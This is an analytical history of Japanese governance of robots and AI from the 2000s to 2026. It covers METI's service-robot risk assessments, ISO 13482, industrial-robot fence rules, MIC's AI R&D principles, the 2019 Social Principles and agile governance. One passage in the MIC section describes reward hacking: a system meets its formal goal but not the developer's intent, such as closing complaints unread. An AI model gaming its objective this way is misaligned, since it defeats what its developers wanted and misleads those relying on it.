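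The seven robots fell into three groups. Fujitsu's 50-kilogram Enon and the security company ALSOK's 90-kilogram Reborg-Q moved among the public, greeting or guiding people. A 135-kilogram cleaner from Fuji Heavy Industries and two medical transport robots, from Tsumura and Matsushita, worked in offices, hospitals or factories. Two small crawlers, from Asante and Daiwa House, hunted termites under floors and above ceilings. Most of the seven were still in development.

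The reviewers looked for "critical hazards", meaning significant dangers that the designer could identify and had reduced but not removed. For the robots in public places, the main one was the robot falling over. Tests with a child-sized crash dummy used a head-injury value, also used by car makers, that measures how violently a collision jolts the head. The value was below 10 when a moving robot ran into the dummy, but 1,400 when the robot tipped over with the dummy hugging it. Life-threatening injuries become probable above 500, and the car industry sets its limit at 700 or 1,000, depending on how it measures.

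The reviewers placed the fall in the upper part of the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") range, where a risk is undesirable but tolerable if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost far more than it achieves. They did not reject the robot, but recommended that the manufacturer tell users to keep it away from places such as staircases. This advice is sensible, but it does little to address the measured case, because a child can also pull a robot over on a flat floor.

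To weigh cost against risk, the laboratory borrowed a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a negligence case in 1947. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an injury without it and *L* the loss if the injury happens. A manufacturer that omits the precaution is not negligent if

*B > P × L*.

As an illustration, a safety controller might add 300,000 yen to the cost of a robot and prevent an injury that would cost 50 million yen. If the chance of the injury over the robot's life is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 50,000 yen, and the manufacturer may leave the controller out. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 500,000 yen, and the manufacturer should fit the controller. With a new kind of robot, nobody has the accident record needed to tell these two cases apart.

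Cost did influence the designs. The robots' control signals did not meet the international standard for safety-critical electronics, except for a fail-safe bumper on the cleaning and transport robots. Kabe and colleagues explain that compliance would have made up most of the production cost at that stage. The companies instead limited where the robots went and relied on users to take precautions, which also made the robots less useful.

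The reviewers also wanted their judgment to help a manufacturer defend itself in court, so they asked whether a reasonable alternative design could have avoided each critical hazard, a test from American product liability law. METI's guidelines were voluntary, but Japan's Product Liability Act already made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, and the Robot Policy Committee wanted further study of how the act would apply to robots. A company that ignored the guidelines faced no fine, but it might have had to explain its decision to a judge after an accident.

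### Harm that nobody listed

*Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, who worked in Taiwan, examined a gap in this approach. Industrial robots repeat known movements in an isolated space, but next-generation robots would adapt to homes and streets their designers had never seen and would decide some of their actions themselves. Weng, Chen and Sun used the term "open-texture risk" for the danger of harm from behaviour that a designer could not list in advance. In legal philosophy, "open texture" refers to the way any general rule leaves some cases undecided. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, does not settle whether a child may bring a toy car.

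A household robot could cause such harm without any fault in its parts. Suppose it learns to bring a pill box whenever someone in the living room calls for it, and one day a visiting grandchild calls. The robot would bring the child the pills with its motors, bumper and stop button all working. An engineer who has thought of this case can add it to the list and deal with it, but another house will present a new case. The Tokyo reviewers had the same difficulty. They defined critical hazards as ones that a designer could identify, although for the cleaning and transport robots they also included the "unforeseeable risk" that a user might create by modifying the machine.

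Another approach was to give the robot general principles and let it work out the rest. The best-known such principles were Asimov's three laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself as long as that does not conflict with the other two. Chiba University's robot charter drew on them. In its announcement of 26 November 2007, the university describes it as a charter for education, research and development in intelligent robot technology, and says that it will limit this work to peaceful uses. Such a charter is addressed to researchers rather than robots, and researchers can argue about what it means.

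Weng, Chen and Sun doubted that Asimov's laws could ever be a suitable foundation for machines that make moral decisions and keep people safe. To obey the first law, a care robot, for example, would have to recognise every person, foresee every kind of harm and know what to do when each option hurts someone. Helping a reluctant patient to stand may cause pain, but leaving the patient in bed may cause sores. The laws state the aim, but achieving it depends on the robot's judgment, which engineers do not know how to guarantee.

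Under the "safety intelligence" proposal, a robot would have built-in limits intended only for safety, within a wider legal framework. This is more modest than giving a robot a conscience, but an engineer still has to set the limits beforehand. The injury log in METI's 2007 draft was a useful complement because manufacturers would have learned from it which hazards they had missed, though only after someone was hurt.

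### From guidelines to certificates

Companies can use a guideline to think about safety, but a hospital buying a robot wants to know whether it passed a test. In 2010 METI's industrial machinery division admitted that Japan still lacked established techniques and standards for robots in contact with people, and said that these robots would not spread widely if the government left them to the market. A five-year project, from fiscal 2009 to 2013, was meant to establish those techniques and standards.

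Companies developed robots while research institutes worked out how to test them. Panasonic contributed a bed that turned into a wheelchair, Toyota a vehicle for a standing or seated rider, and Cyberdyne a powered suit that helped the wearer move. ALSOK and Fuji Heavy Industries, whose robots the Tokyo laboratory had reviewed, also took part. The partners first drafted the safety criteria in words and later added measurable limits. METI paid for a test centre in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, where engineers could tilt robots, crash them into dummies, run them until they wore out and check their resistance to radio interference.

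The project also gave Japan material for an international standard. Discussion of the standard had begun at an international meeting in 2006, and Japanese experts led much of the drafting. The Japan Automobile Research Institute, a partner in the project, proposed detailed test methods to the working group. The standard, ISO 13482, took effect in February 2014. It covers personal care robots outside medicine, including mobile servants, machines that assist the body and machines that carry a person. By February 2015, four robots had obtained certificates under it after tests in Tsukuba, according to *New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015).

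ISO 13482 is voluntary in Japan but has more legal weight in the European Union, which accepts it as a way to meet the binding Machinery Directive. Machines covered by that directive need a CE mark before they can go on sale. Japanese companies therefore had to consider European law even though their own government asked only for cooperation. It was also unclear whether European authorities would treat some life-support robots as medical devices, so the Japanese government planned talks with the EU to clarify this.

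Other Japanese bodies have since used similar methods. The agriculture ministry's draft guidelines for robotic farm machinery, *ロボット農機に関する安全性確保ガイドライン（案）*, take their risk terms from ISO 12100 and call for manufacturers to repeat risk assessment and protective measures. They bar driverless tractors from moving autonomously on public roads and allow only the user in the field. In 2019 Japan adopted JIS Y 1001, a standard for companies that run services with robots, which shifted some attention from the machines to the companies operating them.

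In the most recent example, the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) published a guide to evaluating AI in robotics, *AIロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, in July 2026. A robotics subgroup prepared it. The government founded Japan AISI in 2024 to develop and carry out safety evaluations. The guide is evidence that an AI institution has taken up robots, but it is harder to show that robot policy produced the institution.

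### The fence around factory robots

Japan had binding rules for industrial robots. In 1981 an industrial robot killed a worker in Japan for the first time, according to the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association (中央労働災害防止協会, 2018) in *機能安全活用実践マニュアル* ("Practical manual for using functional safety"). Fujimori (藤森) writes in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots") that the labour ministry's 1972 safety ordinance originally had no special provisions on industrial robots. The ministry added them in 1983. Employers had to keep people away from moving robots with fences or similar guards, and with devices that stopped the robot when someone entered. Employers who break the ordinance can be prosecuted.

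These rules stayed in force through the declarations and guidelines of the 2000s. Car workers had to stay behind a fence, while people could meet a 90-kilogram robot in a shopping centre under voluntary guidance. Factory robots were treated more strictly for practical reasons. They were often heavier and faster, they had already killed people, and employers had legal duties to their workers that did not extend to shoppers. METI, which promoted the robot industry, wrote the guidelines for next-generation robots, while the labour ministry was responsible for factory safety.

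Foreign standards then began to diverge from the Japanese rules. The first international standard for industrial robots, from 1993, had drawn on a Japanese standard based on the 1983 rules. The 2006 revision introduced "collaborative operation", in which a specially designed robot and a worker share a space and may touch each other. For example, a worker can guide the robot's arm to a part by hand and let it carry the part away. The robot must meet conditions such as limited force, limited speed, a monitored stop or a safe distance from the worker.

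At the labour ministry's request, Saito, Hoshi and colleagues studied whether Japan should allow collaborative operation, and reported the results in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (2015). In 2011 they surveyed 36 robot manufacturers and 14 companies that used robots. Of those who answered, 42 percent expected to permit collaborative operation, which was enough for the ministry to go ahead. The survey also found gaps in safety practice. Some 44 percent of manufacturers and 36 percent of users did not collect information on accidents or near misses. Among manufacturers, 39 percent had no design criteria for guards, and 40 percent of all respondents had no colour code for warning lights.

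The sample was small, and fewer than half of the companies approached replied. If more careful companies were more likely to reply, the results understate the problem. Many of the companies still lacked the information needed for a proper risk assessment after almost three decades under binding rules. Service-robot start-ups working from a voluntary guideline were very unlikely to have been better prepared.

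Saito and colleagues therefore proposed making risk assessment compulsory, with written records modelled on the EU's "technical file". The ministry adopted the documentation requirement in modified form. On 24 December 2013 it changed its official interpretation of Article 150-4, the provision on fences, without changing the ordinance's text. Robots rated at 80 watts or less were already exempt from the fence rule. The new interpretation also let people work beside a more powerful robot if a risk assessment showed that it posed no danger to them, or if the robot met the international standard. Ikeda's (池田) *サービス･介護分野で人と協働するロボットの安全評価* ("Safety evaluation of robots that work with people in services and care") lists a technical file and a declaration of conformity among the conditions.

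Employers gained freedom in how they protected workers, but they were still required to protect them. Japanese officials therefore already had an example of combining a compulsory goal with a flexible method when they began writing rules for AI. In 2018 the safety association still counted around 30 accidents a year with industrial robots, and in more than half of them a robot had caught or struck someone.

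As a researcher at the National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health, Ikeda co-wrote both the study of the seven service robots and the paper on the 2013 change, and his institute was a partner in METI's life-support project. Some of the same experts therefore worked on robot safety under both voluntary and binding rules.

### Test zones and the New Robot Strategy

Some companies first had to get round laws not written with robots in mind. Traffic law, for instance, did not provide for walking robots on pavements. A national special-zone scheme allowed local governments to obtain exceptions from particular rules within their areas. Fukuoka Prefecture used the scheme to amend its traffic regulations, and by 2006 companies had tested robots there in real surroundings for more than 70 days. The prefecture later used guide and cleaning robots in public buildings and at events. The Robot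 Policy Committee noted that the zones could create new paperwork, but thought that the flexibility and publicity had helped.

Later sites had other purposes. Tsukuba allowed trials of electric personal vehicles on public roads. Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo, offered closed schools for trials of care robots. The government planned another site on the coast of Fukushima for robots that work on land, at sea and in the air. Officials can use trials in a zone to decide whether to change a binding rule while keeping it in force everywhere else.

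In February 2015 the government made such changes national policy in the *New Robot Strategy*. By then Japan was worried about its lead. Its share of the world's working industrial robots had fallen from 43.5 percent at the end of 2003 to about 23 percent in 2012, and China had become the largest buyer. The government wanted a "robot barrier-free society", in which people and robots of all sorts would live and work together every day. It planned robot projects worth 100 billion yen, funded partly by private investment. It also planned a new council of companies and researchers to coordinate the work, and a robot Olympics in 2020.

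The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization promised to balance removing rules with making them, but its plan leaned towards getting robots into use. Seven items in the plan concern laws that affected the use of robots, including those on radio waves, medical devices, care insurance, road traffic, aviation, infrastructure and high-pressure gas. One item deals with consumer protection, for which the government planned mainly to analyse accident reports and consider what was necessary.

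Japan could still adopt binding rules quickly when officials saw a danger. The strategy left open whether small drones needed their own rules. In April 2015, staff found a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office. By September, the Diet had amended the aviation law to restrict where and how people could fly drones, with fines for offenders.

In 2006 the Robot Policy Committee had defined a robot as an intelligent machine with sensors, a control system and a drive system. It explicitly excluded "search robots", which are programs that exist only on a computer. In its 2015 strategy, the government wrote that this definition might no longer be adequate, because networks and artificial intelligence could allow the control system alone to do a robot's work, without any motors of its own. Several remedies in the 2007 guidelines, such as padding a robot's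 arm or reducing its weight, would not apply to such a program.

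## From robots to AI principles, 2014 to 2019

In 2013 Honda wrote that research on the ethical problems of household robots had only just begun. The next year the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), an association of AI researchers, founded an ethics committee. Over the following five years, most new Japanese principles came to cover AI in general, whether or not it was part of a robot. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) presented a set of principles to other governments in 2016 and expanded it in 2017. By 2019 the Cabinet Office was treating AI as "highly complex information systems in general" and mentioned robotics only as a related technology.

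### A code for researchers and their machines

JSAI's committee drafted a code in the first half of 2016, debated it at the society's annual meeting in June and then took comments online. The board approved the final version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, in 2017. Most of it concerns the conduct of JSAI's members. They must respect privacy, accept responsibility for keeping AI under control and warn all of society of any danger they find in technology they have developed. Anyone who reports misuse should suffer no loss for doing so.

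Article 9 applies to AI itself, which must follow the same policies as the members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Yutaka Matsuo (2017), who chaired the committee, likened this to Asimov's laws. He expected the idea to appeal to a country familiar with Astro Boy and Doraemon, a cartoon robot cat. He also mentioned the European debate about giving robots legal personhood.

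Nobody could apply Article 9 as it stands, because it holds AI to rules written for JSAI's members. A ban on harming others makes sense for a machine, but Article 8 tells members to "always strive for self-improvement", which few safety engineers would demand of an AI system without further conditions. Matsuo presented Article 9 as a way to start a discussion, and quoted with approval a panellist who said the public first needed to know that AI researchers "are not mad scientists". JSAI had no immediate plan to check research or submitted papers against the code.

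Because Matsuo named the cartoons, Article 9 is the best evidence that popular culture influenced Japanese AI ethics in these years. However, JSAI is a learned society, not a ministry. Matsuo also sat on the AI panels of MIC and the Cabinet Office, but neither adopted a duty for AI itself.

### Eight principles for the G7

MIC became involved in AI through telecommunications. *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018), by the law professor Souichirou Kozuka, traces the work to a study group on the "intelligentization" of information and communication technology that began in early 2015. The group's twelve members were engineers, economists and industry representatives. A larger panel of 47, including a few lawyers, first met in February 2016 to study AI systems that communicate over networks.

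That panel was still at work in April 2016, when Japan hosted the communications ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister and later its prime minister, proposed eight principles for AI research and development. In its handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, MIC set them out roughly as follows:

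- Transparency: people can explain and verify what the system does.
- User assistance: the system helps users and gives them suitable choices.
- Controllability: humans can control the system.
- Security: the system is robust and dependable.
- Safety: the system does not endanger the life or body of users or others.
- Privacy: the system does not infringe anyone's privacy.
- Ethics: developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
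- Accountability: developers answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

The other ministers did not adopt the list. Takaichi said they generally supported her call for further discussion, as reported in The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting* (2016).

MIC said its reference point was the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The handout does not mention robots.

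### MIC's draft guidelines of 2017

In October 2016 MIC's policy research institute convened a new panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to turn the principles into guidelines. The panel's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) added a ninth principle, collaboration, under which developers should make their systems able to connect and work with other systems. The panel described the guidelines as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law", arguing that AI was still too early in its development to regulate. A Japanese version of the text has only "non-binding".

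The guidelines cover AI systems that can connect to a network, including robots and cloud services. They exclude work done in a laboratory or other closed space. Under the controllability principle, developers should test a system in such a space before releasing it. They should also consider whether humans, or other trustworthy AI systems, could monitor it, shut it down or cut it off from the network.

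The panel was already concerned about "reward hacking", a problem that has little to do with a robot's hardware. It occurs when a system formally achieves the goal its developer set but not what the developer wanted. For example, a program that earns points for every customer complaint it closes might learn to close complaints without reading them. The panel took the term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by the American researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues.

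All nine principles are phrased mildly. Developers should "pay attention" to transparency, for instance, but need not disclose their algorithms, source code or training data. Kozuka points out that the panel avoided questions of legal liability and did not discuss enforcement. A developer who explains how a system works might leave users to bear the risk of using it. But Kozuka thinks the guidelines could serve as a "safe harbour", since a developer who followed them could at least show good faith after an accident.

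### The Social Principles of 2019

The Cabinet Office began its own review in the spring of 2018, and its panel met eight times that year, according to Maruyama in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*. Kozuka had expected some friction with MIC. MIC's panel was aiming for a "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live in harmony with AI networks, while the Cabinet had already committed itself to "Society 5.0", in which sensors, data and AI help to solve social problems. The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted in March 2019, follow the Cabinet's concept, referring repeatedly to Society 5.0 and never to the Wisdom Network Society.

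The principles start from three values, namely human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles follow from them in the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*:

- Human-centric: AI must not infringe constitutional or international human rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
- Education and literacy: everyone should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
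- Privacy protection: people should have a real say in how others manage their personal data.
- Security: society should assess the risks of AI and avoid depending on one or a few types of it.
- Fair competition: a country or company that dominates AI must not use its position to collect data unfairly.
- Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI should not discriminate unjustly, and people should receive explanations suited to the situation.
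- Innovation: the government must remove rules that hold back useful AI.

The Cabinet Office addressed these principles to society as a whole, and especially to lawmakers and officials. It left developers and companies to set and follow more specific principles of their own. CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* describes the aim as realising the three values through AI, rather than restricting AI to protect them. That description fits most of the document, although the Cabinet Office also warned against becoming too dependent on AI or using it to control people's behaviour.

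### Looking for the robot years in the AI principles

To test for shared wording, the table compares the 2006 report of METI's Robot Policy Committee with the two main government texts on AI.

| Subject | Robot report, 2006 | MIC draft guidelines, 2017 | Social Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living together | Robots that coexist (*kyozon*) with people | People live "in harmony" (*kyosei*) with AI networks | People use AI "as a tool" |
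| Safety | Reduce risk in the design, then add protective measures | "Intrinsic safety" and "functional safety" | Assess and manage risks |
| Public acceptance | Safety makes society more receptive | Information and dialogue improve acceptance | Mechanisms to ensure trust |
| Social need | Ageing and a shrinking workforce | Low birth rate and ageing | Low birth rate, ageing and labour shortage |

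Kozuka found "no trace" in MIC's guidelines of the supposed Japanese love of robots, and thought that stressing culture would have been useless, or even a hindrance, to a government seeking international agreement. "No trace" is slightly too strong, because where the English text has "live in harmony", the Japanese has *kyosei*, the usual word for coexistence in later AI policy. But METI used a different word for living with robots, and by 2019 the Cabinet Office preferred to call AI a tool.

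The term "human-centric" does not come from robot policy either. Fujitsu sold a product called Human Centric AI Zinrai in 2015. The term also appears in the European Union's AI ethics guidelines, which MIC included in its *Comparison of AI guidelines*.

The safety principle in MIC's guidelines is the closest match to the method in METI's robot guidelines. It applies only to AI systems that could do harm "through actuators or other devices" (an actuator is a motor or other part that moves something). Under this principle, developers should reduce the danger itself, for instance by limiting the energy of the moving parts, and also add controls such as automatic braking. The panel also used an accident involving "a robot equipped with AI" as an example of when designers should be able to explain a decision.

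However, MIC's panel may have drawn directly on the machinery standards behind METI's method. It recommended "relevant international standards", but Kozuka could not tell which ones it meant. The panel cited the OECD on privacy and security, and two American texts on controlling AI, but none of METI's work on robots. Even its passage advising that AI be tested in a closed space, similar to the robot test zones, cites the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

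#### The people who worked on both

Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, is an obvious candidate for having carried ideas from robot ethics into AI governance. Hirano chaired the MIC committee that drafted the nine principles, sat on the council for the Social Principles and helped represent Japan in the OECD's AI expert group. Hirano also wrote *Robot Law*, whose subtitle refers to the coexistence (*kyosei*) of AI and humans. The book came out in November 2017, four months after the guidelines, according to Hirano's slides for a talk on product liability for robots. Earlier, Hirano had worked in the legal department of Fuji Heavy Industries, a maker of cleaning robots. But the only Japanese government posts listed in the CV in Hirano's (平野, 2025) *AI法案とAI制度研究会* are on MIC and Cabinet Office panels, not on METI's robot panels.

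Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, has a better claim to have influenced the AI principles of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). He published eight "laws of robot" at the end of 2015, and MIC presented its eight principles four months later. He also joined MIC's panel. But in Hitachi Review (2019), he recalled that the proposal had not met with "the proper understanding and acceptance".

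Shimpo, the specialist who most clearly brought robot law to MIC's panel, favoured harder rules than the panel wrote. Shimpo had wanted international rules that were "to a certain extent mandatory", arguing that Japanese people care so much about complying with the law that unclear rules discourage them from developing new technology. The ministries usually argued the opposite, that regulation would stifle innovation. In *The Pathway from Non-Binding Principles to Universal Principles* (2020), Shimpo again argued for a basic law on AI instead of non-binding principles.

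Shimpo's other speciality was privacy. *Fumio Shimpo*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists him as a former vice-chair of the OECD's working party on security and privacy. MIC's reliance on the OECD guidelines is at least as consistent with this background as with robot law.

A few other members had worked with robots or care technology. Norihiro Hagita directed a robotics laboratory, and Noriko Kondo ran a study group on technologies that assist elderly people. But the AI panels overlapped much more with each other. Ten of the 25 members of the Social Principles council had also served on MIC's conference or its committees. Several AI panel members later worked on robots. By fiscal 2020 Shimpo, Hiroshi Nakagawa and Arisa Ema were on a Robotics Society committee on the law and ethics of robots, according to its report by Inatani and Asada (稲谷 and 浅田, 2021).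 Some of the same people also remained in AI policy. In August 2024 Matsuo chaired the first meeting of the government's study group on AI legislation, with Hirano as a member and Takaichi attending as science and technology minister, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

#### Institutions and methods

METI was only an observer on MIC's panel. MIC did have some experience with robots, since the Robot Policy Committee listed it in 2006 as developing technology for "network robots". That work may have helped interest the ministry in connected machines, but it was a research project, and the link between the 2015 study group on communication technology and the 2017 guidelines is much better documented.

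The approach to physical safety, which appears in one of the nine principles, is the method most likely to have come from work on robots. Other practices, such as convening an expert panel and revising guidelines as technology changes, were common in Japanese government.

### AI robots by 2050

The Moonshot research programme brought robots and AI together again. In December 2019 a working group proposed the idea behind the programme's Goal 3, that by 2050 robots would learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, "evolve" in intelligence and act alongside people. In *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019), the group imagined care robots working unattended in people's homes, robots running scientific experiments, and "life-partner robots" that accompany a person from birth to death.

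The group thought that robots and AI had often developed separately. Engineers had built industrial robots to work in isolation from people, while AI had mainly communicated with people through networks. This supports the view that Japan's AI principles did not simply grow out of its robot policy. The group wanted to combine robots and AI partly because it thought Japan had "overwhelming competitiveness" in industrial robots, although it also thought the country had fallen behind in AI.

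Such a robot would be hard to assess with METI's 2007 method, because it would keep changing its own behaviour and need reassessment after leaving the factory. The working group acknowledged that ethical, legal and social issues needed discussion, but its three targets concern what the robots should be able to do.

It also predicted that AI that learns and evolves as humans do would "soon stall", and gave this as a reason to start developing AI and robots together. This forecast was poor, because the AI models that have since most concerned the Japanese government are software and improved quickly without bodies. The goal of coexistence between people and robots has lasted longer in research funding than in the principles for AI.

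### Four other causes

Japan's habit of governing by request explains the form of the AI principles better than the robot guidelines do. Kozuka calls MIC's guidelines "state-induced self-regulation". Japanese officials have also used this tool elsewhere when no statute exists and they fear that an early law could stifle a technology. Some European countries have instead made new technologies more acceptable through strict liability, under which an operator pays for harm even without being at fault. Japan has rarely done this, with exceptions for mining and nuclear power, and later for pollution that had already caused widespread damage.

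This explanation also has a weakness, because the Asilomar AI Principles, which academics and industry leaders wrote in the United States in 2017, are voluntary too. Japan's approach was therefore distinctive less for being voluntary than for having a ministry organise the drafting. Administrative guidance also works best with a few companies that a ministry knows well, but MIC wanted to reach developers worldwide.

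Industrial policy better explains what the government asked for and what it avoided asking for. MIC's panel wanted to spare developers an "excessive burden", and the Cabinet Office made innovation one of its principles. METI had similar aims for robots. Much of the resemblance between the robot and AI documents could come from this shared wish to build an industry. Competition between ministries also helps explain why the government produced two sets of AI principles in less than two years.

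The labour shortage explains why Japanese governments wanted robots and AI so much. In 2006 the Robot Policy Committee noted that deaths had exceeded births by about 10,000 the year before. The Moonshot group expected the working-age population to fall from about 75 million to 53 million by 2050. But the shortage does not explain why Japan chose voluntary rules, since Italy and Germany are ageing too and both later came under the EU's binding AI law.

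The two policies differ most because Japan depended on foreign AI, a problem the robot guidelines had not prepared officials for. Japanese companies made most of the robots METI had in mind, so a Japanese guideline could reach them. But people in Japan could use AI services from companies abroad, and MIC's panel gave this as a reason to seek international agreement. Its principle of collaboration covers open interfaces and fair licensing of essential patents, which matter most to companies that must connect to someone else's system. The Cabinet Office worried openly that AI resources might become concentrated "in a specific country". It did not name the country, but the Moonshot group ranked the United States ahead in both basic and applied research and described China's growth as remarkable.

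### Did the principles only promote AI?

James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) asks whether this was "ethics-washing", meaning the use of ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation. Wright analysed official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviewed three experts who had served on the committees. He mainly criticises the study of "ethical, legal and social issues" (ELSI), the method that Japanese committees mostly used. Wright argues that it suited the government's utopian picture of a high-tech future, and that its progressive language hid "a deeply conservative approach" that reproduces inequality and discrimination.

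Considerable evidence supports the first part of this charge. Matsuo wanted to reassure the public about researchers, MIC's panel grouped two of its nine principles under improving acceptance, and nobody proposed a way to enforce any of them. The Social Principles council was also close to industry. Eleven of its 25 members held posts at companies such as Sony's research laboratory, Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. No member represented a trade union or an organisation for minorities or foreign residents, although the Cabinet Office had written that governance should include people who struggle to make themselves heard.

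Kozuka wrote five years before Wright, but the article contains material for the best reply to Wright. MIC's panel met informally, outside the councils that normally prepare laws, and Kozuka thinks this left it freer to work from a vision of society instead of brokering a deal between interests. The panel committed itself to human dignity, academic freedom and freedom of expression. It also said openly that it wanted to promote AI and was not preparing regulation, so there was little of the pretence that ethics-washing usually involves.

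This reply answers the charge of deception better than the one about inequality. The principles condemn discrimination, and the Cabinet Office wanted education in AI for children, workers and the elderly. But the principles included no means of complaint or enforcement, so they gave no direct help to a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Showing that the principles themselves reproduced inequality would require evidence of what companies or ministries did differently because of them.

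### What reached the OECD and the G20

Japan's 2016 proposal led to a series of international meetings. In September 2017, G7 ministers in Italy declared that they shared a "vision of human-centric A.I.", as reported in Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018). The next month, MIC and the OECD held a conference on AI policy in Paris, where two members of MIC's panel presented the draft guidelines. The OECD then formed an expert group, which met in Boston in January 2019, according to Hirano's slides in MIC's *AI's ELSI*. The OECD adopted its AI principles that May.

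Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, writes that Japan's eight principles provided a foundation for these discussions and that the OECD principles reflected them. Yoshinaga cites a report by MIC's own panel for this, so the two lists are worth comparing.

| Japan's proposal, 2016 | OECD principles, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Security; safety | Robustness, security and safety |
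| Accountability | Accountability |
| Privacy; ethics | Part of human-centred values and fairness |
| Controllability; user assistance | No principle of their own |
| None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

Most of the subjects on Japan's list also appear on the OECD's, but this does not prove they came from Japan. MIC had itself drawn on existing OECD guidelines that covered privacy and security, and researchers outside Japan were writing about the safety and control of AI before the expert group met. The OECD also added subjects missing from Japan's 2016 list, including fairness, democratic values and labour rights. MIC's panel had addressed discrimination by 2017, but only in its comments on the ethics principle.

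The comparison also counts against Jecker and Nakazawa's idea that Japanese ethics gives more weight to benefits and Western ethics to harm. Six of the nine principles that MIC's panel proposed in 2017 deal mainly with reducing risks, and only collaboration deals mainly with increasing benefits. The OECD put inclusive growth and well-being first. The Social Principles of 2019 give more room to benefits than MIC's list did, but by then this was in line with the OECD.

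Japan's clearest contribution was to raise the subject with other governments early and keep raising it. Kozuka considers this unusual, since Japan had tended to react to international efforts to harmonise law rather than lead them. Japan then used its presidency of the G20, which includes large countries outside the OECD such as China and India, to widen support. In June 2019 the G20 (2019) said it "supports" principles on the responsible use of AI, which were drawn from the OECD's, but only "takes note of" the accompanying recommendations on national policy and international cooperation.

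Controllability, one of Japan's more distinctive proposals in 2016, did not become a separate principle in the OECD list or in Japan's Social Principles. In November 2025 Yoshinaga suggested it might be worth reviving as AI systems become more autonomous.

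## Guidelines that companies apply to themselves, 2019 to 2026

The Social Principles of 2019 left companies to work out their own rules for AI. A bank that accepted the principle of fairness, for example, still had to decide which groups of customers to compare, how large a difference was too large and who should check. Over the next five years, MIC and METI wrote instructions for such decisions. METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* covered how a company should organise itself. The AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 combined this text with MIC's guidelines for developing and using AI, according to MIC's outline of the first version.

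MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) gives three reasons for keeping to soft law. Japan hopes AI will make up for its shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed duties might discourage innovation. The ministries therefore set goals and let companies choose how to reach them.

### The agile governance loop

METI calls its method agile governance. A company that adopts it goes through these steps:

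1. Analyse the conditions. The company considers the benefits and risks of an AI system over its whole life, what the public will accept, and its own experience with AI.
2. Set goals. The company decides whether to go ahead. If it does, it writes an AI policy or adopts the ministries' common principles as its own.
3. Design the system. This means the management system, including the staff who compare each product with the goals, their training and the plan for incidents.
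4. Operate the system, keep records and tell outsiders how it is working.
5. Evaluate whether the management system works, and improve it.
6. Analyse the conditions again when they change, for example because of a new law, and revise the goals if necessary.

MIC and METI want the same cycle to run in regulation, markets and social norms, and promise to keep revising the guidelines themselves.

The appendix, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), divides the loop into 14 goals and illustrates them with invented companies. One company sorts possible uses of AI by how the public would react. People would probably reject some uses however well the company explained them. They would accept others after a full explanation, or after an explanation where necessary, and some uses carry little risk in any case.

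A company that considers its risks minor may decide not to set goals. The ministries hope that it will then publish this decision and the reason for it. This resembles the "comply or explain" rule in corporate governance codes, except that no stock exchange requires the explanation.

### What changed from the robot method

| Robot risk assessment, 2007 | Agile governance |
|---|---|
| Describe the users, place and purpose, and list the hazards | Analyse risks, benefits, public acceptance and the company's experience |
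| Estimate likelihood and severity | Estimate likelihood and severity |
| Judge whether the risk is acceptable | Decide whether to go ahead, and set goals |
| Change the design, then add protective devices | Design a management system |
| Warn and train users | Operate the system and explain it to outsiders |
| Repeat after every change to the machine | Evaluate, and repeat when outside conditions change |

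In both methods a company assesses its own product, but the robot method was about a machine and agile governance is mainly about an organisation. An engineer who had assessed a patient lift did not need to assess it again unless someone altered it. A company with an AI service may have to repeat its assessment even if it has altered nothing, because a new kind of attack has changed the risk. Its goals may change too. The goal of not dropping patients stayed the same, but public opinion on programs that screen job applicants can shift from one year to the next.

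The AI guidelines also lack the robot method's useful fixed order of design first, then guards, then warnings. The ministries mention avoiding, mitigating, transferring and accepting a risk, but do not rank them. A company can therefore accept a risk it could have removed through design and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

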